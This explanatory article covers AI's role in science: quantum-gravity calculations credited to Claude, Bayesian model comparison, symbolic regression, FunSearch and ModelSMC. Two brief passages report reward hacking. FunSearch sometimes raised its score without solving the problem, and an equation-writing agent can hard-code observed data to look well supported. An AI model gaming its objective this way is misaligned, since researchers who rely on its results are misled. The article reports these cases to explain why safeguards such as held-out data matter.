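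Another test used the last part of the signal. A newly merged black hole vibrates like a struck bell, and general relativity predicts the pitch and fading rate of every tone from the black hole's mass and spin alone. The main tone of GW250114 had a pitch of about 250 hertz and faded within a few thousandths of a second. Physicists can nearly always find a mass and spin that match a single tone, so the test needs a second tone to compare with the one those values predict. The physicists found a second tone that agreed with the prediction to within about 30 percent.

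Other theories of gravity could also fit within a margin of 30 percent. A different analysis allowed the tones to depart from general relativity but used the whole signal. It found the main tone within a few percent of the predicted pitch. Louder signals will narrow these margins. A faster network can produce the estimates sooner, but someone still has to find a comparison that could prove the theory wrong.

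### The Hawking–Page transition

The two problems that Claude solved in November 2026 belong to the search for a theory of quantum gravity, which would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. Both problems have right and wrong answers that don't depend on any observation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems* (2026) describes both results.

The first goes back to 1983, when Hawking and Don Page studied heat in anti-de Sitter space, an imaginary universe whose curvature keeps heat from escaping. At low temperatures it contains a gas of particles. Above a certain temperature, a black hole becomes the more probable state, and the change is sudden, like water boiling.

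Physicists can also use holographic duality to describe this universe with a quantum theory that has no gravity. That theory is N = 4 supersymmetric Yang–Mills theory, a relative of the theory of quarks. When its particles interact strongly, the description with gravity is an ordinary curved space with black holes. Weak interactions make the quantum calculation possible, but space then no longer has a definite shape. By 1999, physicists knew that a transition also exists when the interactions are weak, but not whether it was sudden.

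In 2003, Ofer Aharony and colleagues reduced this to the sign of one number. Near the transition, the free energy, which the system tends to minimise, has the approximate form

F(u) = a·u² + b·u⁴

The Polyakov loop, u, is zero in the cold state and grows in the hot one. The number a falls as the temperature rises, and b is the number they needed. Further terms, left out here, make it hard for u to grow beyond ½.

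For example, with b = −1 and a = 0.3, F is 0 at u = 0 and 0.0125 at u = ½, so the system is in the cold state. At a = 0.2, F at u = ½ is −0.0125, so the system is in the hot state. The jump from u = 0 to u = ½ happens at a = 0.25. With b = +1, u stays at 0 until a falls below zero, then grows smoothly, reaching 0.1 at a = −0.02 and 0.2 at a = −0.08. A second smooth transition follows when u reaches ½.

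Working out b takes a three-loop calculation, with three levels of quantum corrections and a very large number of terms. Aharony and colleagues did this in 2005 for a simpler theory and found a negative number, but the full theory remained unsolved. *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives Claude's answer as b = −1.481 × 10⁻³ λ², where λ is the strength of the interaction. This is small but negative, so the transition is sudden.

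A negative b also produces a third state. In the example with a = 0.3, F has a hump at u = 0.39, between the cold state and the hot one. The system is in equilibrium there, but any small disturbance moves it away. Hawking and Page's universe has three matching states: the gas, a small unstable black hole and a large stable one.

A physicist set the problem and checked the result against several known cases. One instance of Claude coordinated the work, while others independently solved separate pieces. They checked the pieces with several programs and methods, and against exact solutions and earlier publications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026), another Claude calculation using a different method gave the same answer. The paper, dated 7 November, credits an internal Claude research model without naming a version, while Anthropic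 credits Fable 5.2.

One part of the calculation has less support because some of its coefficients come from a single method. The paper estimates that an error there would not change the sign of b. The result also covers only weak interactions. Physicists already knew that the transition is sudden when the interactions are strong, but nobody has shown that it stays sudden at the strengths in between.

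Claude had already done a long calculation in the same theory. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026), a former theoretical physicist, describes challenging AI companies to calculate the outcome of a particle collision to nine loops. Claude solved the problem about a month later. He had chosen a problem that physicists knew how to solve in principle, where the obstacle was the amount of computation. He thought this would be a more informative test than a mathematical puzzle, because nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone has found it.

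### The modular bootstrap

Claude's other result concerns a method for ruling out theories of quantum gravity. It applies to a simplified universe with two dimensions of space instead of three. Holographic duality links gravity there to quantum theories in one dimension of space, and each of these has a list of possible energies Δ, starting with 0 for empty space. A number c, called the central charge, roughly measures how many moving parts the theory has. From the list, physicists form the sum

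Z(y) = Σ e^(−2πy(Δ − c/12))

The sum Z describes the theory on the surface of a doughnut, where one circle stands for space and the other for time. Swapping the two circles must not change the sum, so any consistent theory must satisfy Z(y) = Z(1/y).

This single condition already limits the energies. Write x for 2π(Δ − c/12), so that empty space has x₀ = −πc/6. Taking the first and third derivatives of the condition at y = 1 and combining them gives

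Σ x · (x − x₀) · (x + x₀ − 3) · e^(−x) = 0

Empty space contributes nothing, because its factor x − x₀ is zero. If every other state had an x above 3 − x₀, all the other terms would be positive and could not add up to zero. So at least one state must have an energy no higher than c/6 + 3/(2π), or about c/6 + 0.48.

Simeon Hellerman published the original argument in 2009. He removed the states that every such theory contains and obtained almost the same limit, c/6 + 0.47. In terms of gravity, his result means the universe must contain something besides empty space and ripples in it, and it limits how heavy the lightest such thing can be. Black holes start at an energy of about c/12. For c = 120, that is 10, while Hellerman's limit is about 20.5, so a theory with only gravity and black holes passes this test easily.

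Using more derivatives lowers the limit. By 2019, computer calculations suggested that it approaches c/9.1 for large c if physicists use only the states' energies and ignore their spins. Anthropic describes Claude's result as the exact limit of the simplest version of the technique. With an exact limit, physicists know when to stop refining a method and add something new to it, such as the spins.

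A limit of this kind is much easier to check than to find. A reader can check it by multiplying out the factors in the sum above and confirming that the terms are positive. Proving that no better limit exists takes a separate argument, such as giving a list of energies that satisfies the condition and reaches the limit exactly.

Physicists can also look for lists of energies that work. *Descending into the Modular Bootstrap* (Thaler, June 2026) presented a machine-learning search for such lists. The search found evidence of an obstruction for some theories with a small central charge. A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof, because a valid list may exist where the program didn't look.

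### A proposal for a new theory

Neither DINGO nor Claude's calculations changed the theory they started from. Claude's value of b doesn't depend on what LIGO detects, and it describes a universe that isn't ours. DINGO's estimates are about real black holes, but its equations come from general relativity.

The AI's contribution is harder to judge when the work proposes a theory. *GPT-6 против Claude* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a new quantum description of gravity by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI. He worked on it for several months in constant dialogue with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens (the pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes). He is the only author, and he did not specify which parts the model solved or how independently it worked.

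Chandrasekaran's theory starts with a flash of light and a later point where its rays could meet again. The rays enclose a region of space and time, and he built the theory on that region's boundary, without fixing the shape of space beforehand. From this he derived Einstein's equations at low energies, with a first quantum correction. He also derived the formula for a black hole's entropy. This entropy measures how many hidden microscopic states the black hole has, and it grows with the surface area. A small correction to the formula matched one that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by a completely different method.

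These results are encouraging, but any serious theory of quantum gravity has to reproduce them. Jonathan Oppenheim, who also works on quantum gravity, examined the paper with the help of a group of Claude agents, which listed 21 known problems with this type of approach. They judged that Chandrasekaran had solved one fairly small problem, avoided seven, dealt with six by making assumptions and left seven untouched. Oppenheim accepts that the agents may have got some details wrong, but he thinks the paper doesn't support its main conclusions well enough.

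His objections concern the mathematics, and more calculation may settle them. Whether the theory describes nature is a separate question. The theory does not yet include matter, and Chandrasekaran still has to derive a testable prediction that distinguishes it from rival theories.

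## Building a model: searching for the equations themselves

Physicists who analyse merging black holes start with equations they trust, those of general relativity. A pharmacologist studying a hormone, or a psychologist studying how rats learn from rewards, has no theory that exact and must also search for the equations themselves. This search is called model discovery.

Hodgkin and Huxley searched for their equations by hand. As Darth Sahara recounts, the equations reproduced the nerve cell's measured activity only when one variable was raised to the fourth power. With that variable to the first power, the potassium current would rise immediately after a change in voltage, but the recordings show a delay. No choice of the other parameters would have fixed this.

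Macke and colleagues extend simulation-based inference to this search by treating the equations as unknowns too and assigning a probability to each possibility. Their agent's preference for simple equations follows from Bayes' rule, so nobody has to add it by hand.

### Two diners or three

Suppose the smudged receipt also hides how many people ate. The colleague now has two scientific models to compare:

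total = a + b + error

total = a + b + c + error

Every share, including c for a possible third diner, has the same prior as before, 25 euros with a standard deviation of 10. The receipt still reads 60 euros, with an error of about 2.

Both can match the receipt perfectly, the first with shares of 30 and 30 and the second with 20, 20 and 20, so comparing best fits gives a tie. Bayes' rule instead uses the average of the likelihood over all the parameter values, weighted by the prior:

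p(x | m) = ∫ p(x | θ, m) · p(θ | m) dθ

Here m is the scientific model. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood, or the evidence. Astronomers use it to choose between models of a neutron star with one hot spot and models with two.

For two diners, the colleague expected a total of 50 euros with a variance of 204, so the probability density at 60 euros is 0.0219 per euro. For three, the colleague expected 75 euros with a variance of 304, so the density at 60 euros is 0.0158. The ratio of the two densities, about 1.4, is the Bayes factor. This is weak evidence for two diners, and someone who started with even odds should now put the chance of two at 58 percent. If the same group ate together ten times, chose its dishes afresh each time and always paid 60 euros, the ten factors would multiply to about 26.

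Most of the factor of 1.4 comes from the extra unknown. Three uncertain shares spread the possible totals more widely, so each total gets less probability, which gives a factor of 1.22. The remaining factor of 1.13 comes from 60 being slightly closer, relative to the spread, to what two people should spend than to what three should.

The penalty applies only to complexity that isn't needed to explain the data. If the total had been 75 euros, the Bayes factor would have been 3.8 in favour of three diners, and at about 63 euros the two models would be equally supported. A third scientific model could keep the two diners and add an unknown correction for discounts and extras, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 30. Because this model could match almost any receipt, it gives a total of 60 a density of only 0.0115. The density under the plain model with two diners is 1.9 times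 as high.

Bayes factors are more sensitive to the prior than parameter estimates usually are. If the colleague had expected 20 euros per person instead of 25, the same receipt would have favoured three diners by a factor of 2.2.

They also fail to catch one kind of cheating. Someone who has seen the receipt could propose the scientific model "total = 60 + error". It has no unknown shares, so it is not penalised, and its density at 60 is 0.199, about nine times that of the version with two diners. The marginal likelihood penalises adjustable parameters but not numbers written into the equation after looking at the data. A second receipt of 45 euros would almost rule this scientific model out. An agent that writes its own equations can cheat in the same way, which is another reason to withhold some data from it.

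### Symbolic regression

The oldest automated approach to model discovery, symbolic regression, searches for a formula that fits a table of numbers. Suppose someone has measured how fast the table-tennis ball accelerates at different speeds:

| Speed v (m/s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 9.81 | 9.25 | 7.57 | 4.77 | 0.85 |

A typical program works as follows:

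1. It writes many short random formulas from a list of building blocks, such as v, constants and the four basic operations.
2. It adjusts the constants in each formula to fit the table.
3. It scores each formula by its error, with a charge for length.
4. It keeps the best formulas and alters them, by changing a symbol or swapping parts between two formulas, and returns to step 2.

The best straight line through these numbers is 10.93 − 1.12v, which is off by as much as 1.12. Replacing v with v × v and adjusting the constants gives 9.81 − 0.14v², which fits exactly. With noisy real measurements, adding a v³ term would almost always reduce the error a little, so the program needs to penalize longer equations.

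The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with length. If a formula has five entries, each either v or a constant, there are about 115,000 ways to choose them and join them with the four operations. With ten entries there are 1.3 trillion, although many of these are the same formula written differently.

A language model can narrow the search. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) presents LLM-PySR, in which a language model reads a description of the variables and the results so far, then proposes which variables, operations and combinations to try and how long the formulas may be. Fixed rules remove invalid proposals. PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program, then runs the search and fits the constants. The language model never writes the final formula. At the end, the system favours simple formulas and deletes unnecessary terms.

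On AI-Feynman, a set of test problems built from equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, LLM-PySR had an average score of 0.958, compared with 0.922 for PySR alone. LLM-SR and DrSR, which give the language model a larger role, scored 0.892 and 0.665. The lead over PySR alone is small next to the reported spread of the scores, which was 0.165 for LLM-PySR and 0.237 for PySR. The difference in token use is clearer. LLM-PySR used about 91,000 tokens per problem, compared with 2.2 million for LLM-SR and 2.8 million for DrSR. At least for short formulas, ordinary search handles much of the task well, and a language model helps most by directing that search.

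Symbolic regression still depends on someone to supply the building blocks. If the right formula includes the ball's height, because the air gets thinner higher up, a program whose list contains only v will never find it. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) makes this objection more generally. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued that scientific discovery has a logic, but according to the essay he described only how to search through hypotheses once someone has stated the problem and chosen the basic terms. Such a search leaves out the harder problem of finding those terms and deciding what is worth explaining.

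### Switching components on and off

Many scientific models consist of standard parts. For example, a scientist modeling a nerve cell has to decide which kinds of ion channel to include, because the cell may not have every kind. Schröder and Macke (2023) extended simulation-based inference to this decision in *Simultaneous identification of models and parameters of scientific simulators*.

Their method adds a switch for every optional part. The scientist lists the parts and gives each combination a prior probability. The computer then draws a combination of switches and parameter values for the parts that are on, and runs the simulator. After many runs, a neural network learns to estimate from data the probability of each combination and its parameter values.

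In the dinner example, one switch would represent the third diner and be on in half of the simulations. Given a receipt for 60 euros, a well-trained network would put the probability that the switch is off at 58 percent, the same figure the Bayes factor gave. It would also return the shares for each case. The network learns the answer from the simulated dinners, so nobody has to calculate a marginal likelihood.

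Schröder and Macke applied the method to data from monkeys making decisions and from mouse nerve cells. With ten optional parts there are 1,024 combinations, and one trained network covers them all. Because the method returns a probability for every combination, it can show when two different sets of parts explain a recording about equally well.

This approach works only if the right part is on the list. Macke's group later said that it assumes a fixed set of components and doesn't refine them. A language model can write a part that isn't on the list.

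### Programs written by a language model

FunSearch, the best-known system for letting a language model search in this way, began in mathematics. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind built it to find out whether language models could discover new knowledge. One problem they gave it, the cap set problem, is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, without any three lying on a line.

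FunSearch used the language model to write a short program, called a priority function, that scores every point, rather than to choose the points directly. A fixed program then added points in order of their scores, skipping any that would complete a line, and counted the points in the final set. FunSearch put the best functions into the next prompt as examples to improve on. After many rounds, it found cap sets that mathematicians had not known.

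Because the results were programs, the researchers could read them. They noticed symmetries in the solutions and improved the search by restricting it to solutions with those symmetries. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, noted that FunSearch sometimes tried to hack the objective, which means raising the score without solving the intended problem. In scientific modelling, the equation "total = 60" would be such a hack.

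To apply FunSearch to science, researchers replace the size of the cap set with a measure of how well a program explains data. In 2025, Pablo Castro and colleagues did this with behavioural data, in work led by Google DeepMind. According to *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), their system, CogFunSearch, uses a language model to repeatedly alter programs to raise the likelihood of the observed behaviour.

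A common experiment of this kind lets a rat choose between two ports, each of which sometimes gives a reward. In a standard scientific model, the rat assigns a value V to each port and updates the value of the one it chose:

V ← V + α · (r − V)

Here r is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate. The rat goes left with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_left − V_right))), where β measures how strongly the values affect its choice. If both values are 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 5, a reward on the left raises V_left to 0.65 and the chance of going left again to 68 percent. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the choices the rat made.

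CogFunSearch can fit the parameters α and β, and it can also rewrite the rule, for instance by adding a tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its outcome. Castro and colleagues used data on reward learning from humans and two other species. For each species, the programs they found predicted the choices better than the best published scientific models.

Neural networks trained directly on behaviour also predict choices well, but psychologists can't easily read a theory from them. A program of a few dozen lines is easier to read, though a search that rewards only likelihood can still produce a jumble of special cases. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* therefore adds checks that human modellers usually do themselves. Another system, GeCCo (Generating Computational Cognitive Models), relies more on what the language model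 can do from its prompt and turns a description of the task directly into candidate scientific models.

### The Tübingen group's system

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSMC, a system that matches the post's description of this step. All three of the post's authors worked on it. Macke and Gedon are among the paper's co-authors, two other co-authors work at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, and Anthropic provided credits for the work.

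Their complaint about earlier systems is that researchers had defined them by their prompts and procedures, without saying what exactly the search was supposed to estimate. ModelSMC has an explicit target, the posterior over programs, p(m | x). The system keeps a population of candidate programs, each with a weight, and repeats this cycle:

1. If a few candidates hold most of the weight, it drops light candidates and copies heavy ones.
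2. It leaves some candidates unchanged. For each of the others, a language model writes a revised program, using the candidate's recent ancestors, comments on how they performed and a description of the task.
3. It runs each new program with parameter values drawn from the prior. TabPFN, the pretrained network that Vetter and colleagues used to fit nerve cells, estimates the likelihood from these runs.
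4. It averages the likelihood over the prior to get the marginal likelihood, which determines the candidate's new weight.
5. The language model writes comments on the result for the next round.

For step 1, the system measures how concentrated the weights are, much as physicists calculate the sample efficiency of DINGO's draws. In the experiments, a run generated about 150 new programs, normally with 5,000 simulations each, or about 750,000 in total. The amount of computation required is the first limitation that Wahl and colleagues list.

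They began with a test that left out the language model. The computer picked candidates at random from a list of 20 known probability distributions, one of which had produced the data. In every setup, the correct one grew to about 80 percent of the population. It could not reach 100 percent because the system kept replacing some candidates at random. The test shows that ModelSMC identifies the right answer once it has been proposed, but does not show whether a language model would propose it.

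Wahl and colleagues next compared ModelSMC with two alternatives on simulators of a textbook epidemic, a kidney and the Hodgkin–Huxley nerve cell. One alternative was FunSearch+, a version of FunSearch that also fits parameters and uses likelihoods. The other was a simplified ModelSMC that repeatedly revises a single candidate. The table gives the median of −log p(x | m) for the best candidate over ten runs. Lower values are better.

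| Task | FunSearch+ | ModelSMC | ModelSMC, single candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | −48,794 | −45,835 | −57,028 |
| Nerve cell | 254.6 | 256.0 | 243.3 |
| Kidney | not applicable | 42.9 | 36.5 |

The kidney simulator is written in R, and FunSearch+ works only with Python programs. Wahl and colleagues describe the results as comparable, but the single-candidate version has the best median on all three tasks, so keeping a population didn't lead to better individual programs. Its benefit is that it returns a set of weighted alternatives, which a single chain of revisions can't do.

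Taken literally, the difference between 256.0 and 243.3 for the nerve cell would correspond to a Bayes factor of more than 300,000. But luck in the search also has a large effect. With a population of five candidates, the median was 248, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 238 to 267. If separate runs end with programs that far apart, 150 attempts are too few to explore the possibilities, and the weights rank only the programs that the language model happened to write.

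Changing other parts of the system had little clear effect. Cutting the simulations per program from 5,000 to 200 raised the median from 256 to 267. A shorter prompt gave 262. Using squared error instead of marginal likelihood for the weights gave 265, with an interval up to 342. Switching to a small language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, gave 254, slightly better than the default.

#### The kidney

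The kidney test started from a published simulator of how the body controls potassium in the blood. The hormone aldosterone makes the kidneys excrete more potassium. Wahl and colleagues replaced the equation for aldosterone with a constant and asked ModelSMC to supply the missing mechanism. The data came from an experiment published in 1972 with four diets, each high or low in potassium and high or low in sodium. Each diet had five time points, with one measurement of potassium and one of aldosterone at each, for a total of 40 numbers.

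In every run, ModelSMC gave most of the weight to a narrow group of equations that closely resembled the one Wahl and colleagues had removed, and almost none to equations with a different kind of regulation. They conclude that the data are sufficient to rule out broad classes of hypotheses. That could explain the agreement, but the language model could also have proposed few serious rivals, since scientists had published the original simulator in 2022 and the role of aldosterone is in medical textbooks.

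#### The nerve cell

For the nerve cell, the researchers gave ModelSMC a standard Hodgkin–Huxley simulator with eight parameters and nothing removed, along with ten real recordings from the Allen database. They asked it to add ion channels that would improve the simulator's match to the recordings. This is closer to actual research because the standard simulator has known discrepancies with real recordings, and there is no known correct model to compare the result with.

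The ten runs produced 1,445 candidate programs. Wahl and colleagues sorted them, with a language model's help, into 11 types according to the channels each one added. Programs with an M-type current, a slow flow of potassium, came first in nine of the ten runs. Some highly rated programs combined it with a second current, such as a persistent sodium current. The added currents improved the simulated voltages most clearly in spike-frequency adaptation, the slowing of a cell's impulses during a long stimulus.

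This result is sensible, and more convincing because it appeared in nine of ten runs. But physiologists first described the M-type current in 1980 and have long known that it slows firing. ModelSMC identified a known channel that was missing from a simplified simulator, which is useful work of the kind a specialist does. It is still unclear from the recordings which second channel, if any, belongs with it.

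### Missing mechanism or faulty simulator

An agent can also mistake an error in the simulator for new science. If the table-tennis ball falls more slowly than predicted, the equation may be missing a force or the simulator's time steps may be too long, and one fall time isn't enough to tell which.

*NeuronDiscover* (Xie, 2026) presents an agent for this problem. It studies how substances move through the fluid around nerve cells and how the cells respond. For each explanation, the agent tracks together the probability that the mechanism is real and the probability that the simulator is inaccurate, and it chooses experiments that would separate the two. In simulated worlds, with a limit of 16 experiments, it settled an average of 4.0 causal relations per world, versus 3.4 for the best competing method. The rate of false support was 5 percent. Choosing experiments without considering simulator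 error settled 2.9 relations, and considering both the mechanism and simulator error settled 3.8.

With real recordings from cortical nerve cells, the averages fell to 1.94 for the agent and 1.53 for its competitor. The agent could choose among these existing recordings but could not run new experiments. In the simulated worlds, the correct answers came from a more precise version of the same kind of simulator, so an error that both versions share would go unnoticed.

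### Recall or discovery

Language models learn from much of the scientific literature, so one that returns the right equation may be reproducing it from its training data. The epidemic in the ModelSMC comparison comes from a 1927 scientific model, and the AI-Feynman problems come from some of the most widely read physics lectures, so high scores on either are poor evidence of discovery.

Recall can be useful. A scientist who recognises a drag force saves a great deal of time, and ModelSMC formally uses the language model's tendencies as its prior over programs. But an unusual idea may never come up. If the language model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a certain mechanism at each attempt, the mechanism will appear in only about 14 percent of runs with 150 attempts. ModelSMC's mathematical guarantee assumes an unlimited population, exact likelihoods and some chance of proposing every plausible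 program. Wahl and colleagues name the language model's ability to propose relevant structures as a bottleneck. They treat whether such systems find new mechanisms or rediscover known ones as a separate question from whether their framework is valid.

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) introduced 239 problems designed to make recall less useful. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that each problem comes with a short description of the variables and a table of numbers, and that the problems fall into two groups.

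The first group has 111 problems that rearrange known equations. Its creators solve each equation for one of its input variables, and the AI model has to find the new form. For example, in a problem based on kinetic energy, E = ½mv², the model might be given energies and masses and have to find the equation for speed, v = √(2E/m). It can't simply repeat the familiar version, but it could still recognise the physics from the description, recall the law and do a line of algebra, so this group offers only partial protection against memorised answers.

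The other 128 problems combine known terms with invented but plausible ones. For the falling ball, the equation might be

dv/dt = g − (k/m)·v² + 0.4·sin(3v)

Only the first two terms are in textbooks, so the solver has to infer the third from the data. Scoring covers both how well the formula predicts and whether it is the right formula, since a wrong one can fit well within the range of the data.

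In the tests reported in *LLM-SRBench* in April 2025, the best combination of method and AI model scored 31 percent. AI models have become far stronger since, so the number shouldn't serve as an estimate of what they can do now. It does suggest that good results on textbook equations had made the systems of the time look better at discovery than they were.

*PhysGym* (2025) keeps the physics the same and varies how much background knowledge an agent receives before experimenting on simulated physical systems. If the agent finds a law when the variables have names like "mass" and "charge" but fails when they are called x and y, it was probably relying on recall. An agent that succeeds in both cases must have learned from its experiments.

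*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) tested language models on unknown programs, formal languages and equations. The models made poor use of data that someone else had collected and did better when they could choose their own inputs. One common error was to assume a structure that wasn't there, a form of misleading recall.

Benchmarks with invented equations can rule out memorisation, but nature did not produce those equations. Real problems without a known answer avoid this drawback, but their results are harder to check. The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought* compares the situation to the arrival of the spectroscope, an instrument that splits light into its colours. In the 1860s, unexplained lines in sunlight led scientists to propose new elements. One of them, helium, was real, but scientists took decades to establish that another, coronium, did not exist.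 The essay predicts that AI-guided search will produce both real discoveries and false ones.

One case from neuroscience has no obvious answer to recall. Harris (2025), a neuroscientist at University College London, described how an AI system looked for an equation for tuning curves, which show how strongly a nerve cell responds to different stimuli. After each attempt, the language model received a score and graphs comparing the curve with the recordings. Neuroscientists had usually described these curves with a bell curve. The AI system replaced its fixed power of 2 with an adjustable parameter p:

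response = exp(−|x/σ|^p)

Here x is the distance from the cell's preferred stimulus and σ sets the width. With p = 2, the curve has a rounded top, and the response at a quarter of σ from the centre is 94 percent of its maximum. With p = 1, the top comes to a point, and the response at the same distance is 78 percent of its maximum. The search took 45 minutes and used $8.25 worth of tokens.

Statisticians have long used curves of this shape, so the formula may well have been in the language model's training data. But the data can't have included the finding that the formula describes these cells, because, as Harris says, people could have come up with it but didn't. The new equation also correctly predicted a pattern in the activity of the whole population, although the AI system's task had involved only single cells.

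Most cells had a p of about 1, which gives the curve a pointed top. A pointed curve contains more fine detail than a rounded one. When it is split into waves, the variance of the k-th wave shrinks roughly as 1/k⁴, while for a bell curve it shrinks much faster. Neuroscientists had already measured an exponent of about 4 in the population and could now explain it. The same equation also accounted for cells that track the direction of an animal's head. Harris notes that humans did this part.

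## Interpreting a model: from equations to an explanation

ModelSMC's search ends with a set of weighted programs. Someone still has to work out what the programs mean, the step that Macke and colleagues call "Lost in translation". Even when everyone accepts an equation, an explanation written for a colleague can leave out part of its meaning.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on machine learning in Communications of the ACM, says that the task of interpretation "appears underspecified" and that researchers want it for very different reasons. Interpreting a scientific model can mean saying what each term stands for, identifying which parts produce a behaviour, or stating the result so that another scientist can use it. Someone can succeed at one of these and fail at another, even when the model is a one-line equation.

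### The growth of a dugong

Dugongs are large sea mammals that eat seagrass. A set of measurements from 27 of them is a common exercise in statistics courses, and the usual curve for it is roughly

L = 2.65 − 0.97 · 0.86^t

where L is the length in metres and t is the age in years. This gives 1.82 metres at age one, 2.19 at five and 2.44 at ten.

Two of the three numbers are easy to explain. A dugong's length approaches 2.65 metres as it ages, and each year the gap between its length and 2.65 metres shrinks by 14 percent, leaving 86 percent. The third number, 0.97, is the gap at age zero, so the equation gives a newborn a length of 2.65 − 0.97 = 1.68 metres. Real newborns are only about 1.2 metres long. The youngest animal in the data was a year old, and the curve is wrong for the months before that, so interpreting 0.97 from the algebra alone would overstate the length at birth by about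 half a metre.

A scientist can find out which part of a model produces a behaviour by changing the parts one at a time. In this equation, dugongs grow 12 centimetres between their first and second birthdays, but only 3 between their tenth and eleventh. Raising 2.65 to 3 makes every animal 35 centimetres longer but doesn't change its yearly growth. Raising 0.86 to 0.95 makes growth slow much more gradually, so the slowdown comes from the 0.86.

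What slows the growth of the animal is harder to say. The same curve, written as a rate of growth, has two equivalent forms:

dL/dt = 0.151 · (2.65 − L)

dL/dt = 0.40 − 0.151 · L

In the first form, a dugong grows towards a target length. In the second, it gains 0.40 metres a year and loses an amount that rises with its size. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy explained growth in roughly the second way, as a balance between building tissue and breaking it down. The two forms are the same equation, so measurements of length against age can't distinguish them, but a feeding experiment might. If extra food raised the gain by 10 percent without changing the loss at any given size, adults would reach 2.9 metres. If dugongs grow towards a fixed length, extra food might get them there sooner, but they would still stop at 2.65 metres.

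Stating the result for other scientists takes yet another skill. They need a statement they can calculate from, such as "Dugongs are 1.82 metres long at age one, and each year the gap between their length and 2.65 metres shrinks by 14 percent. Individuals differ from this by about 10 centimetres, and the data cover ages 1 to 31." This is more useful than "Dugongs grow quickly when young and then level off," which is true of most mammals and can't be used to calculate anything. The first statement doesn't explain why growth slows, but a biologist could use it to work out the length of a five-year-old without seeing the equation, and would know from the age range not to use it for newborns.

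A result can also be correct and clearly stated but of no interest to the people who receive it. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes building BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, with Claude. Similar calculations turn up in very different sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. Schwartz then worked with specialists to steer the toolkit towards questions that mattered in their fields.

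### BoxingGym

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an explanation is useful to someone else. An agent receives a goal and runs a series of experiments, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. It then writes an explanation for a novice, a language model that has seen none of the experiments. The novice makes predictions from the explanation, and their accuracy is the agent's score for model discovery. Gandhi and colleagues limit the explanation's length because they want it to be concise as well as predictive.

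The experiments take place in ten simulated environments:

| Environment | What the agent can observe | What it has to predict or find |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sources | Signal strength at any point | The signal elsewhere, or where the sources are |
| Delayed rewards | Choices between money now and money later | Other choices, or how steeply the person discounts the future |
| Spread of a disease | Number of infected individuals at a chosen time | Later infections, or the infection rate |
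| School test | Whether a student answered a question correctly | How ability and difficulty determine the answer |
| Dugongs | Length at a chosen age | The growth curve |
| Peregrine falcons | Population at a chosen time | Population at other times |
| Breast cancer surgery | Whether a patient is alive, time since surgery, spread of the cancer | Survival of new patients |
| Predators and prey | Both populations over time | Later populations |
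| Emotions | How people judge a gambler's feelings after a game | Judgements of other games |
| Moral dilemmas | Which group people think a driverless car should save | Other choices |

Each environment is a short probabilistic program. Programs also simulate the human participants, and a language model turns their answers into sentences. Experiments therefore cost almost nothing to run, and because Gandhi and colleagues wrote the programs, they can compare every prediction with the correct rules.

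To score a prediction, they subtract the squared error of a constant guess from that of the agent or novice, then divide by the variance of the possible outcomes. The constant guess is the average outcome over all settings, which requires no experiments. A score of zero means the prediction was no more accurate than the constant guess, and lower scores are better. For example, if the constant guess had a squared error of 0.06, the novice had a squared error of 0.02, and the outcomes had a variance of 0.05, the score would be −0.8. If the score were positive, the novice would have done better by ignoring the explanation and always guessing the average.

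They score the choice of experiments separately, by expected information gain:

EIG(d) = E[H(θ) − H(θ | y, d)]

Here d is the experiment, y its result and θ the unknown parameters. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is the average over possible results. If the quantity being measured and the measurement error both follow bell curves, the gain from a measurement is ½ · log₂(1 + V/N), where V is the variance of the quantity beforehand and N the variance of the error. In the restaurant bill example, reading the receipt at the start gains 2.8 bits and asking the waiter about Anna's share gains 1.8, so the colleague should read the receipt. After that, a second independent reading gains only 0.5 bits and asking the waiter gains 1.4, so an agent that kept rereading the receipt would get a poor score.

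The formula assumes that the form of the scientific model is right and only its parameters are unknown. Gandhi and colleagues can rely on this because they built the environments, but a scientist who doubts the equation itself can't.

They tested six AI models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and OpenThinker, a Qwen variant with extra training on mathematics and code. The smaller Qwen and OpenThinker models had 7 billion adjustable weights, and the larger ones had 32 billion. Each agent had five runs per environment. The larger models consistently beat the smaller ones, and the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally beat the open ones. But all of them struggled to choose experiments and find the rules, and some environments remained hard even for the best models.

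Gandhi and colleagues also tested a setup called Box's Apprentice, which gave the agent more help. The language model wrote a statistical program after ten experiments, the computer fitted it to the results, and the agent could see the fitted program when it wrote to the novice. This did not reliably improve the scores. The novice's score alone isn't enough to tell whether the programs were poor or the agent lost the content of good programs when putting them into words.

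GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by the end of 2026 agents routinely finish much longer and harder tasks. The scores are a baseline from the period of those two models, and the method is the lasting contribution.

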